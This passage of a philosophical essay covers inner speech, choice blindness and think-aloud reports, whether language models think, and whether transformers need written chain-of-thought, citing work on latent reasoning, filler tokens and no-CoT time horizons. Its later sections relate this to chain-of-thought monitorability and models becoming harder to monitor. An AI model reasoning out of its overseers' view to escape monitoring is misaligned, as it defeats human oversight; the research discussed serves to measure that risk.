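Nedergaard and Lupyan propose the name "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech, but many people in their low-inner-speech group reported having some. Their questionnaire also cannot distinguish people who produce little inner speech from people who produce it without noticing. The two tasks that showed a difference were about words, so they are weak evidence on whether people with less inner speech reason worse about objects such as sofas or block towers. People with more inner speech also gave higher estimates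 of how much of the population thinks by talking to themselves, which is the mistake Galton accused Müller of making.

### Sincere reports of the wrong reason

Carruthers's objection to Hurlburt came from a well-known paper about people who are wrong about why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but they said they had chosen based on quality. When the experimenters asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

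Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes that lead to their judgements. When asked what caused a judgement, people name a cause that seems plausible, as an onlooker would. Their answers are often right, but only because the plausible cause is often the real one.

This conclusion is too general. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, a reply to the paper, objects to treating agreement between participants and onlookers as a sign that participants have no access to their own thought processes. The objection is fair, because someone who says they put on a coat because it is cold gives the same reason an onlooker would, and may still know it directly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stockings against introspection misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. A pair's position on the table is not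 a thought, so someone might correctly report thinking that the last pair felt smoother and still have no way of knowing that they thought so because it was the last.

The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found a way to show that a stated reason for a choice could not be the real one. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes how participants looked at two photographs of women whom an independent group had judged equally attractive, and chose the one they preferred. The experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In some trials, the experimenter had used a conjuring trick to swap in the one they had rejected. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports that participants failed to notice conspicuous swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some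 named a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

The false explanations sounded like real ones. According to the British Psychological Society, people explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, emotional engagement and detail as choices they had made. Interviews afterwards suggested that they had not just been too polite to mention the swap.

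The effect extends beyond faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose between two jams or two teas. The experimenters then secretly switched the contents, and shoppers sampled what they thought was their choice again and explained why they had chosen it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

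These choices mattered little, and people may have had few reasons to remember. Choosing between two faces takes a few seconds and may leave only a vague preference. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against trusting people's explanations of their preferences, but weaker evidence against trusting their reports of the steps they took to solve a problem. Someone who has just multiplied 47 by 36, and worked out along the way that 6 × 47 is 282, would be much harder to convince that they had got 292.

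### Thinking aloud

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made a similar distinction in a 1980 reply to the critics of verbal reports. They argued that people can report what they are attending to while they attend to it. Someone holding 282 in mind can say so. But they cannot say how "six sevens" brought up "forty-two", because remembering it involved no intermediate result they could notice. If asked about that, or about anything they have since forgotten, they have to infer an answer. On this account, Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked people for information they had never attended to or could no longer remember.

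The instructions people receive therefore matter. In Ericsson and Simon's procedure, participants say whatever is going through their minds without explaining it. If their thoughts are already in words, they only have to speak them. If they are imagining how a set of pulleys will move, they have to find words for a picture, which takes time and may leave things out. If they were instead asked to justify each step, they would also have to think about reasons they might not otherwise consider.

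This implies that thinking aloud should leave people's success at a task unchanged, but explaining should alter it. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), but people who described or explained what they were doing did better than those who worked in silence. Both kinds of talk tended to make people slower.

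Explaining therefore helps people improve at a problem, but it is a poor way to find out how they would have solved it otherwise. It is reassuring that thinking aloud left average scores unchanged, but this does not prove that the thinking stayed the same. Two people can multiply by different methods and both be right, and an average over 94 studies can hide tasks in which talking helps or harms. An unchanged score also does not show that the reports were complete. The extra time fits Vygotsky's view that people have to expand their inner speech before others can follow it.

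### When to rely on a report

A person's report is good evidence of how they reached an answer only if it concerns something they were aware of at the time, such as an intermediate total. They should give it while they are working or immediately afterwards, before they forget. The experimenter should ask what is going through their mind rather than why they did something, since people asked for a reason will usually give one. Talking should also not have changed how they did the task. If people who talk are as accurate as people who stay silent, that is some evidence that it didn't, and it is stronger evidence if both groups also make the same kinds of mistakes.

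A report is also more credible if it predicts something the speaker did not mean to reveal. Suppose someone multiplying 47 by 36 aloud never says "carry four" and gets 1,652. Leaving out the four gives exactly that answer, so they were probably using the steps they spoke. Now suppose someone says they used the school method but gets 1,908. Forgetting to carry would not easily produce that number, but taking fifty 36s and adding 108 instead of subtracting it would. The mistake is then better evidence of the method than the account is, even if the account is confident and detailed.

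## Whether reasoning in words shows that something thinks

When someone explains how they multiplied 47 by 36, nobody doubts that they were thinking, even if the explanation is wrong. But if a language model writes the same explanation, it is an open question whether anything was thinking.

René Descartes believed that conversation could show whether something thinks. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagined machines that looked and moved like people. He allowed that an engineer could make one ask what you wanted when you touched it in one place and cry out in pain when you touched it in another. But he held that no machine could arrange words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. The test concerns sensible replies rather than speech, since magpies and parrots can pronounce words but can't reply sensibly, while deaf people who invent their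 own signs can reply sensibly without speaking.

Descartes thought that reason works on every occasion, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action. A clock measures time better than any person, but it can do nothing else. He considered it practically impossible for one machine to contain enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life. His remarks suggest an argument from speech to thought:

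1. Something answers sensibly whatever anyone says to it.
2. Nothing could do this by having a separate response ready for each remark, because there are too many possible remarks.
3. So it has a general ability that it can apply to any subject.
4. A general ability of this kind is the ability to think.
5. So it thinks.

Descartes never expected a machine to satisfy the first premise, but language models now come close. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) reports that they reliably pass short, controlled versions of the Turing test. Anyone who accepts the other premises should therefore conclude that some machines think. To reject that conclusion, one has to find a fault in the second or fourth premise, or set a stricter standard for the first.

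### Turing's game and Block's machine

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in his paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In his sample questions, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764. The player's answer, 105,621, is too low by 100, a mistake a person might make.

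Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This happened roughly a quarter of a century later than he predicted. He offered the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, and not as proof of thought. He also accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person, so it could fail the test and still be thinking.

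A machine could also pass without thinking, because people are easy to fool. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a 1960s program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might print a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father, because "father" ranked above "everybody" on its list. The programmer's secretary wanted to talk to it privately and asked him to leave the room.

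Block therefore took the judge out of the test. He considered the proposal that intelligence, by which he meant something like the possession of thought or reason, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He described a machine that has this capacity but does not think. English has a finite number of words, so there are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour. An enormous team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies make sense. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. After the interrogator's next remark, it keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and prints the fourth. Every reply is sensible, but Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because even when it makes a clever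 pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

Block's example shows that sensible replies do not guarantee thought, and that whether something thinks depends partly on how it produces its replies. The example rules out only one way of producing them, so it does not show that machines cannot think. Block accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own, and that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

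No real machine could converse sensibly by looking up stored replies, however. Suppose the interrogator makes 100 remarks in the hour and chooses each from a list of only ten. The machine needs replies for every possible series of choices, and there are 10¹⁰⁰ of these. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a real interrogator could say far more than ten things at each turn. So Block's machine is only logically possible. That was enough for Block, because he was attacking a definition, and a single conceivable exception refutes a definition. But the second premise of the argument from speech is only that such a machine is impossible in practice, and this is true. The argument fails as a proof, but sensible conversation is still evidence that a system has some ability beyond looking up replies.

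### What language models do instead

Language models differ from Block's machine. They memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner point out that this capacity is limited and that models also write text that appears nowhere in their training data. A more careful sceptic says that models mostly interpolate between remembered examples, so they do well when a problem resembles something in the training text and badly otherwise. Some evidence supports this view. Models that could solve advanced mathematical problems have failed on altered versions of old trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A model trained on many copies of the original may give the usual answer even when the wording has changed.

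But models have matched or exceeded people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, and can solve competition problems that require a valid proof. Competitions normally set new problems, so a model cannot simply retrieve the proofs. It may be combining familiar methods, but human contestants do that too. People also let familiar content mislead them. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable, and Millière and Buckner cite work by Lampinen and colleagues that found the same tendency in language models. Such mistakes are therefore weak evidence that models don't reason at all.

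Following Block, researchers have looked at how models produce their answers. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained a network on short programs in which one variable takes its value from another. If *a* is 7, *b* equals *a* and *c* equals *b*, then *c* is 7. The network relied on shortcuts at first, but later developed a procedure for following the chain whatever the variables and values were. The researchers confirmed this by altering the network's internal activity and seeing how its answers changed. Others have found signs of a general procedure for syllogisms in models trained on ordinary text. A model's knowledge of the world can override this procedure. These findings are good evidence for the third step of the argument, at least for some kinds of problem, though the general procedures seem to compete with shortcuts.

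Whether the fourth premise is true depends on what reasoning is. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion, which on most accounts requires beliefs. On less demanding accounts, reasoning only requires applying general procedures to structured representations. Millière and Buckner think the evidence increasingly suggests that models can meet this standard, but call the case that they meet the stricter one tenuous. Thought in the narrow sense combines concepts into judgements. A procedure that follows chains of variables is a good candidate for inference, but it is less clear that a model's internal states are judgements.

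### What each view of language implies

The identity thesis does little to settle whether a model thinks. Müller would agree that anything with real language thinks, but he refused to call a parrot's words language because they expressed no concepts. He would have to ask whether a model's words express concepts, which is much the same question as whether it thinks. Constitutive dependence is slightly more favourable to models. If some human inferences consist partly in forming sentences, a model that moves from one sentence to the next may be doing part of what people do, though the view doesn't settle whether it does the rest.

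On the expressive view, language and thought are separate abilities, so a system could have the first without the second. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, distinguish formal from functional competence, which fits this view. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. For example, it enables a speaker to say that the keys to the cabinet "are" on the table, matching the verb to "keys" rather than the nearer word "cabinet". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Mahowald and colleagues consider it a fallacy to assume that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking, and also a fallacy to assume that a model that reasons badly must be a bad model of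 language.

Mahowald and colleagues describe models that handled the form of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble with what follows from them, for example that if the syntax is better, so is the semantics. In the April 2024 version of their paper, they could still point to many such failures. Some of these, such as GPT-4's difficulty in multiplying large numbers, are now mainly of historical interest.

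The distinction is still useful, but it doesn't undermine Descartes's test, because appropriate replies require functional competence. Rothschild imagines a system that has only formal competence. When he asks why different American states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is good English but useless as an answer, and the system would soon fail Descartes's test. Good grammar is therefore poor evidence of thought, much weaker than good answers on many unrelated subjects.

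Saussure's view gives more reason to expect a model to acquire ideas from text. If ideas get their identity from differences between signs, a large enough body of text should reveal the system they belong to. Millière and Buckner discuss a similar argument by Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that a concept such as justice gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and that text contains plenty of evidence about those relations. But it is disputed whether learning which words tend to go together is enough to grasp how one idea follows from another. Infants seem to group colours before they know any words, so a model would learn from text some distinctions that people first make by looking.

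Rothschild thinks that learning second-hand is an advantage. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" leaves out what the thief looked like, which a video might show, but keeps what the owner most needs to know. A model trained on text therefore receives ready-made categories that a model trained on video would have to learn from the footage. When Rothschild asked GPT-4 what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, it answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off. This answer is reasonable, though a roll standing on its end might not move.

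Experiments could refute his claim that only AI trained on language reasons well across many subjects. He says it would be false if a system trained without language could continue videos in a way that showed a good grasp of causes and of what people do, or could learn new video games as quickly as people. In May 2026 he added that the arrival of models trained to reason supports his conclusions.

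However, text may be such good training material mainly because it records people's reasoning, rather than because it leaves out detail. A written description of a wobbly table often includes someone concluding that the cup will slide off, which a film of the table does not. Models may have learned to reason mainly from such examples. Either explanation would make it plausible that training on language can produce reasoning. But because Rothschild counts anything that draws reasonable inferences as reasoning, his argument better supports the claim that models have a general ability than the claim that this ability is thought.

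Davidson's conditions need separate checks. A model responds to what people say in a way that Malcolm's dog cannot, but Davidson also required a thinker to understand that its beliefs can be mistaken. Writing "I was wrong" isn't enough to show that a model understands this, because it could have picked up the phrase from people. Performance on false-belief tasks is better evidence. Millière and Buckner report that models have matched people on some of these tasks, but Mahowald and colleagues describe earlier models that failed when a story added that someone had told a character where an object really was.

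Another question is whether models have beliefs at all. Millière and Buckner describe four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein propose for an internal state to count as something like a belief. The state should usually be accurate, fit with the model's other such states, be detectable by the same method across different subjects, and affect what the model writes. Researchers have trained programs to detect from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, but some of these programs did worse than chance on the negations of statements they had learned to classify. They had probably detected some feature of the sentences other than truth. This is a problem with the method and doesn't show whether the models have beliefs.

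### From human brains to machines

The separation of language from reasoning in the brain might seem to settle the matter against language models:

1. In people, the language network processes language, and other brain areas do the reasoning.
2. A language model is the artificial counterpart of the language network.
3. So a language model does not reason.

The second premise has some support. Mahowald and colleagues report that researchers can use a language model's internal activity to predict how the human language network will respond to new sentences. This suggests that the two have something in common, but the conclusion follows only if the model does nothing beyond what the language network does. A model could process sentences much as the network does and also contain procedures for arithmetic or logic.

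Training favours such procedures. People use all their abilities when they write, so a model has to reproduce some of the results to predict the text well. Knowing English is enough to predict that a number will follow "47 times 36 is", but not that the number will be 1,692. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because a model was trained to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Similarly, natural selection favoured creatures that reproduced, but it does not follow that reproducing is all people do.

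The evidence from patients does not support the argument either. S.A. could find number rules after losing most of his language, which shows that some reasoning can go on without much language. But the question about a language model is whether something can have language without reasoning. People who speak fluently but reason badly are more relevant to that question. They are a good reason not to rely on fluency alone, but they do not show that a fluent system must reason badly.

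Mahowald and colleagues do not conclude that models cannot think. They accept that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence, and that systems with different internal structures can behave alike. But they suspect that a model would need separate mechanisms for language and reasoning to use language as people do. Such a separation would make a model more like a human brain, so finding one could hardly be a reason to deny that the model thinks.

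### Whether thought needs senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) describes some researchers' argument that language models cannot think because genuine thought requires sensory capacities, which the models lack. He mainly disputes the claim that thought requires such capacities. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything or even form mental images.

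The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who described a man created floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they could not touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be aware of his own existence. This man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers instead imagines an AI system that has no senses and thinks only about arithmetic. It might first judge that 1 + 1 = 2 and later prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Since such a system seems conceivable, he takes it to be possible unless someone finds a hidden reason it isn't. He considers several possible reasons, including the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience, which is plausible for the concept of red but much less so for the concept of two.

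A critic could object that Chalmers assumes what he needs to prove when he describes the system as judging rather than just producing correct sums. Chalmers admits that his arguments are far from conclusive. But given his example, the critic should still explain what seeing or touching would add to a proof about prime numbers.

Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker's thoughts would be limited. It could not fully grasp what red, pain or walking is, and it probably could not think about Barack Obama in particular. If it could use language, it could think about Obama as people think about someone they have only read about, because the use of the name goes back to him, but it would still not fully understand red. On this account, a text-only model that can think could judge that a sofa 95 centimetres wide will not go through an 80-centimetre doorway, because this takes only numbers and an abstract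 idea of width, but it might not be able to imagine turning the sofa as the mover does.

The first premise is also doubtful, particularly for models that accept pictures and sound. Whether these models have senses depends on whether receiving such input is enough or sensing also requires experience. Adding pictures may affect reasoning less than expected. Chalmers reports that versions of GPT-4 with and without images got similar scores on standard exams. He concludes only that a lack of senses does not rule out thinking in language models.

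### Consciousness and moral status

Even if a language model thinks, it may not be conscious, in the sense of having experiences. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and frequent users were more likely to do so. Most philosophers and cognitive scientists think current models are unlikely to be conscious. Some hold that consciousness depends on processes found only in living bodies. Others think a machine could be conscious, but that current models lack the necessary structure, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states. Neither objection depends on how well a model reasons.

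Inferring consciousness from thinking requires the premise that all thinking is conscious. Carruthers would reject that premise, because he believes that people have unconscious thoughts. Chalmers describes his pure thinkers as conscious, but also allows that a thinker could have no experiences at all.

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Whether a thinking machine would have moral status depends on what confers it. If the ability to reason is enough, a machine that reasons has moral status whether or not it is conscious. If moral status requires experiences that feel good or bad, even consciousness might not be enough, because a conscious being that only thinks could have no bodily pain and perhaps no pleasure. Moral status might instead depend on having desires. Millière and Buckner discuss Butlin's argument that having desires takes more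 than pursuing goals. They conclude that most systems built on language models lack desires in a substantial sense because designers set their goals.

If feeling pain is enough for moral status, an animal might qualify even if Descartes was right that its inability to converse proves it has no reason at all.

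## Whether language models need written steps to reason

Language models reason at least in Rothschild's undemanding sense, but they may not need to write out their steps. A person multiplying 47 by 36 may write down 282 and 1,410 before the answer, though someone good at mental arithmetic doesn't have to. Whether a model needs written steps depends on how much it can work out before it writes anything.

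### How a model produces a trace

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a fixed number of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that also reflects the token's position. Each layer updates every vector in two stages. The first stage, attention, takes a weighted average of information from each token and the ones before it, giving more weight to relevant tokens. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, attention can bring in information about "keys", so the model continues with "are". In the second stage, a small network transforms the result. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to choose the next token, adds it to the text and runs the layers again. The model writes both its trace and its answer this way.

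A model with 100 layers therefore does 100 rounds of computation per token, however hard the question is. Writing out steps gets around this limit. When the model processes a new token, its tenth layer can use what the ninth layer computed about earlier tokens, but not what the fiftieth did. Only the chosen token gets from the top layer back to the bottom. Once the model has written "282", its first layer can start from 282. A trace of 1,000 tokens allows up to 100,000 rounds in sequence, each building on the one before.

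### Keeping track of five objects

Suppose five objects stand in a row, A B C D E, and a model receives a long list of instructions, each of which swaps the objects in two positions. Swapping the first and third gives C B A D E. Swapping the second and fifth then gives C E A D B. The model must output the final order.

If the model writes down the order after every swap, each step is easy, because the model needs only the previous order and the next swap. A thousand swaps take a thousand steps. There are only 120 possible orders, so each could be written as a single token.

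A model that answers immediately has to work out the final order from the list within its fixed number of layers. It could combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time, then keep combining the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each doubling of the list adds a round but no layers, so unless there is a quicker method, any such model will fail once the list is long enough.

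Some tasks have a quicker method. To track a coin that is repeatedly turned over, the model only has to count the turns and check whether the total is odd. With five objects, the order of the swaps matters, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, makes the number of layers grow at this rate.

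### What the steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out what transformers can compute under different limits on the number of tokens they write before answering. These tokens are the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Each limit depends on the length of the input, *n*.

| Tokens written first | What transformers can compute |
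|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L |
| In proportion to *n* | Every problem that needs a fixed number of states, such as the 120 orders of five objects |
| Up to a power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, if each unit checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and the number of units grows no faster than a power of *n*. L contains the problems a computer can solve with very little working memory, proportional to log *n*. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of *n*. Deciding whether one airport can be reached from another on a map of one-way flights is in P, but probably not in L or TC⁰.

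The short traces in the second row add little. For an input of a million tokens, log *n* is about 20, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few steps would help. A trace as long as the input helps a great deal. If *t*(*n*) is the number of tokens written, their general result is

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*).

The first part means that a transformer that writes *t* tokens can do anything a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes) can do in about *t* steps. The second part means that a Turing machine can do anything such a transformer can, using memory proportional to *t* + log *n*.

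They proved the first part by showing how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine. Each token records one step of the machine, including what it wrote and which way it moved. The transformer works out the machine's current position from all the earlier moves, then finds the symbol the machine left the last time it was there, so it never has to write out the whole tape.

Attention produces averages rather than totals, which makes the machine's position hard to recognise. If the machine is three squares to the right of where it started, its average move is 0.3 after ten steps but 0.15 after twenty, so the same position gives different averages. Merrill and Sabharwal pair each average with 1 divided by the number of steps, giving (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). Both pairs have a ratio of three to one, so they become identical once the network scales them to the same length, and it can then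 recognise the position.

This part of the proof assumes a slightly idealised form of attention and a small change to how standard transformers scale their vectors. It shows that suitable settings exist but doesn't show that training would find them. The limits on what transformers can do don't depend on those two assumptions or on how good the training is, but they do require that the precision of the network's numbers grow only slowly with the length of the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers that write no intermediate steps inside TC⁰.

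### An unproved assumption

The result about the five objects also depends on the assumption that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not. Most complexity theorists believe this, but proving it would require showing that no TC⁰ circuit can track the objects. If the two classes were the same, a fixed number of layers could be enough for a list of any length. Merrill and Sabharwal's claims about harder problems, such as the flight map, depend on separate assumptions of the same kind.

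*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), from June, describes proving strong limits on TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem. Neighbouring areas have progressed very quickly since then. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), from late November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had expected a lower bound on that exponent to be almost as hard to prove as P ≠ NP. Neither result separates TC⁰ from NC¹, and whether the two differ still seems to have been an open question in early December.

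Even if the assumption is true, it implies little about inputs of ordinary length. Suppose a 100-layer model needed two layers for each round of combining swaps in pairs. It would have enough layers for 2⁵⁰ swaps, about a quadrillion, which is far more than any model can read. Training may never produce this method, and many other problems have no known method like it, so experiments are needed to show how far real models get without writing.

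### Steps without words

The theorem requires extra steps, but the tokens in the proof record a machine's moves and don't belong to any natural language. In 2024, two research groups tested whether networks could also benefit from steps without words.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers on problems such as deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Models that produced a row of dots before answering solved problems that models answering immediately could not. The dots contained no information about the problem, but each gave the network another set of vectors to work with, so it could check different combinations at different dots. The models learned to do this only with special training on examples whose steps could be carried out in parallel. Ordinary language models of the time generally did not benefit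 from such filler.

Dots let a model do more computation in parallel, but they don't lengthen the chain of steps. The next token is always a dot, so it carries none of the top layer's results back to the bottom layer. Dots therefore would not remove the theoretical limit on the five objects.

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Shibo Hao and colleagues lengthened a model's chain of computation without adding written steps. The model used the vector from its last layer as its next input instead of choosing a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of several hundred numbers can carry much more. On a logic task that required searching through many possible inferences, the model did better than one that wrote out its steps. The researchers suggested that a vector can represent several possible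 next steps at once, whereas a written step tends to commit the model to one. On school arithmetic, the model did worse than with written steps but much better than with none.

However, these models had learned from written steps. Hao and colleagues first trained the model on examples that spelled out the reasoning, then replaced the written steps with vectors, a few steps at a time. When they skipped this gradual replacement, the model did arithmetic about as badly as one that answered immediately.

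In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues took a different approach to latent reasoning, or reasoning in a model's internal vectors without words, by training a model to run the same block of layers several times before choosing each token. More repetitions improved its answers on reasoning problems, and the model did not need training examples with written steps. A network that can repeat its layers as often as a problem requires avoids the limit that comes with a fixed number of layers. If the number of repetitions is fixed, the limit still applies, because the repetitions only add a fixed number of layers.

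Filler has also become useful to ordinary commercial models. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics. Researchers told the model to give its final answer as the first token, and it wrote no hidden reasoning. It scored 77%. When they added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, its score rose by about 12 points, though 1,000 numbers did not help more. The numbers have nothing to do with the problems, so they cannot have expressed any of the reasoning. On one set of numerical questions about strategy, however, even ten such tokens reduced the score by 14 points.

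### How much models can do without a trace

Researchers often measure how well models reason without written steps by how long the same problems take people. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes for mathematics and found that horizons without written steps had been doubling every nine months.

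GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of that trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its findings on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For the models AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes.

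The September study used a much wider range of tasks and reached a less certain estimate, between 8 minutes and an hour and probably 15 to 40 minutes. It had 37 sets of problems, and Astra got at least 98% right on ten of them. Fitting a curve to the short-answer sets gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers did not believe this, so they added ten hypothetical sets of much longer problems and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which reduced the figure to 19 minutes. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on problems Astra was never given. The method gave a usable horizon for 16 of the real sets, and half of those horizons were below about three minutes.

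In one task, each item points to another, and the model has to follow the chain. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten links, while the earlier GPT-5.5 got 63% of these right. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of finding rules in coloured grids, Astra scored 55% and GPT-5.5 1%. But Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, a similar number puzzle. People solve these by writing in one number and using it to find the next.

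Minutes of human time are also an imperfect measure of how many steps a problem takes. A student may spend half an hour on approaches that fail, while a model may recognise the right one at once from similar problems in its training. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes the test suite, acknowledges that some questions test factual recall, and that forcing a model to answer immediately is unusual for it and may hide some of its ability. The scores show what models can do without a trace, but not how often they reason that way when they are free to write.

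Written reasoning still helps a lot. Since GPT-4, the length of tasks that models can complete with it has grown about twice as fast as the length they can complete without it, although researchers measured the two on different kinds of task.

### Better prediction and unwritten reasoning

The improvement seems to come largely from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers measure success at this stage by perplexity. If a model gives the tokens that actually follow probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

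exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing out their steps, and that some changes to a network's design also improve this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and reasoning without written steps.

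One likely reason that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at unwritten arithmetic is that ordinary text leaves out most of the working. An invoice for 47 chairs at £36 each gives the total without the partial products, so a model that predicts the total correctly has to multiply without writing them down. Learning to do this lowers its perplexity slightly. But the correlation does not show that better prediction causes better arithmetic, because a model can also lower its perplexity by learning more facts, and developers often improve prediction by building larger networks, which may have more layers.

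Astra's design probably contributed to its results too. According to draganover, Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which repeats layers much as Geiping's model did. If so, part of its lead over GPT-5.5 may come from having more steps available before each token. OpenAI confirms that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps, but this fits either explanation.

### Which kinds of dependence hold

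Constitutive dependence does not hold for all of these models' reasoning, since Astra can solve a hard problem while writing only the answer. The vectors a network computes along the way are not words just because the network can turn them into words, and Hao's vectors could represent several routes at once that a sentence would have to take one at a time. Someone might still reply, as Müller did to Galton, that the words were there but unexpressed, in this case in the vectors. This isn't absurd, since the network learned from words and ends by choosing one. Researchers can examine a network's vectors to see what they represent, which nobody could do with Galton's thoughts.

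A narrower claim is much more plausible, namely that an ordinary transformer has to write to solve some long problems if the assumptions about complexity are right. The written order of the five objects is then a record that the model uses later, like "two hundred and eighty-two" in the multiplication. The model needs steps and somewhere to keep their results, but another system of marks could serve the same purpose as English. It uses English because its developers trained it on English. A defender of the expressive view can accept all this by treating the trace as notes.

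Existing language models show developmental dependence in the sense that they learned to reason mainly from text. Hao's models fit Müller's comparison with leading-strings particularly well, because they needed written steps while learning and could later manage without them. This dependence reflects how developers trained these systems, and it does not rule out a machine learning to reason in another way.

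These results also do not show how people think. The theorem applies to networks in which information can get from the last layer back to the first only as a token. The brain has feedback connections, so activity can pass through the same circuits repeatedly without the person saying anything, aloud or silently. Someone watching five cups change places can follow each swap by eye, which an ordinary transformer cannot do without writing. People have other limits, such as a poor memory for intermediate results, and words may help with those. But a person might instead picture the cups or move five coins on a table. Only experiments on people can show which of these methods they use or whether they could manage without words.

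## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

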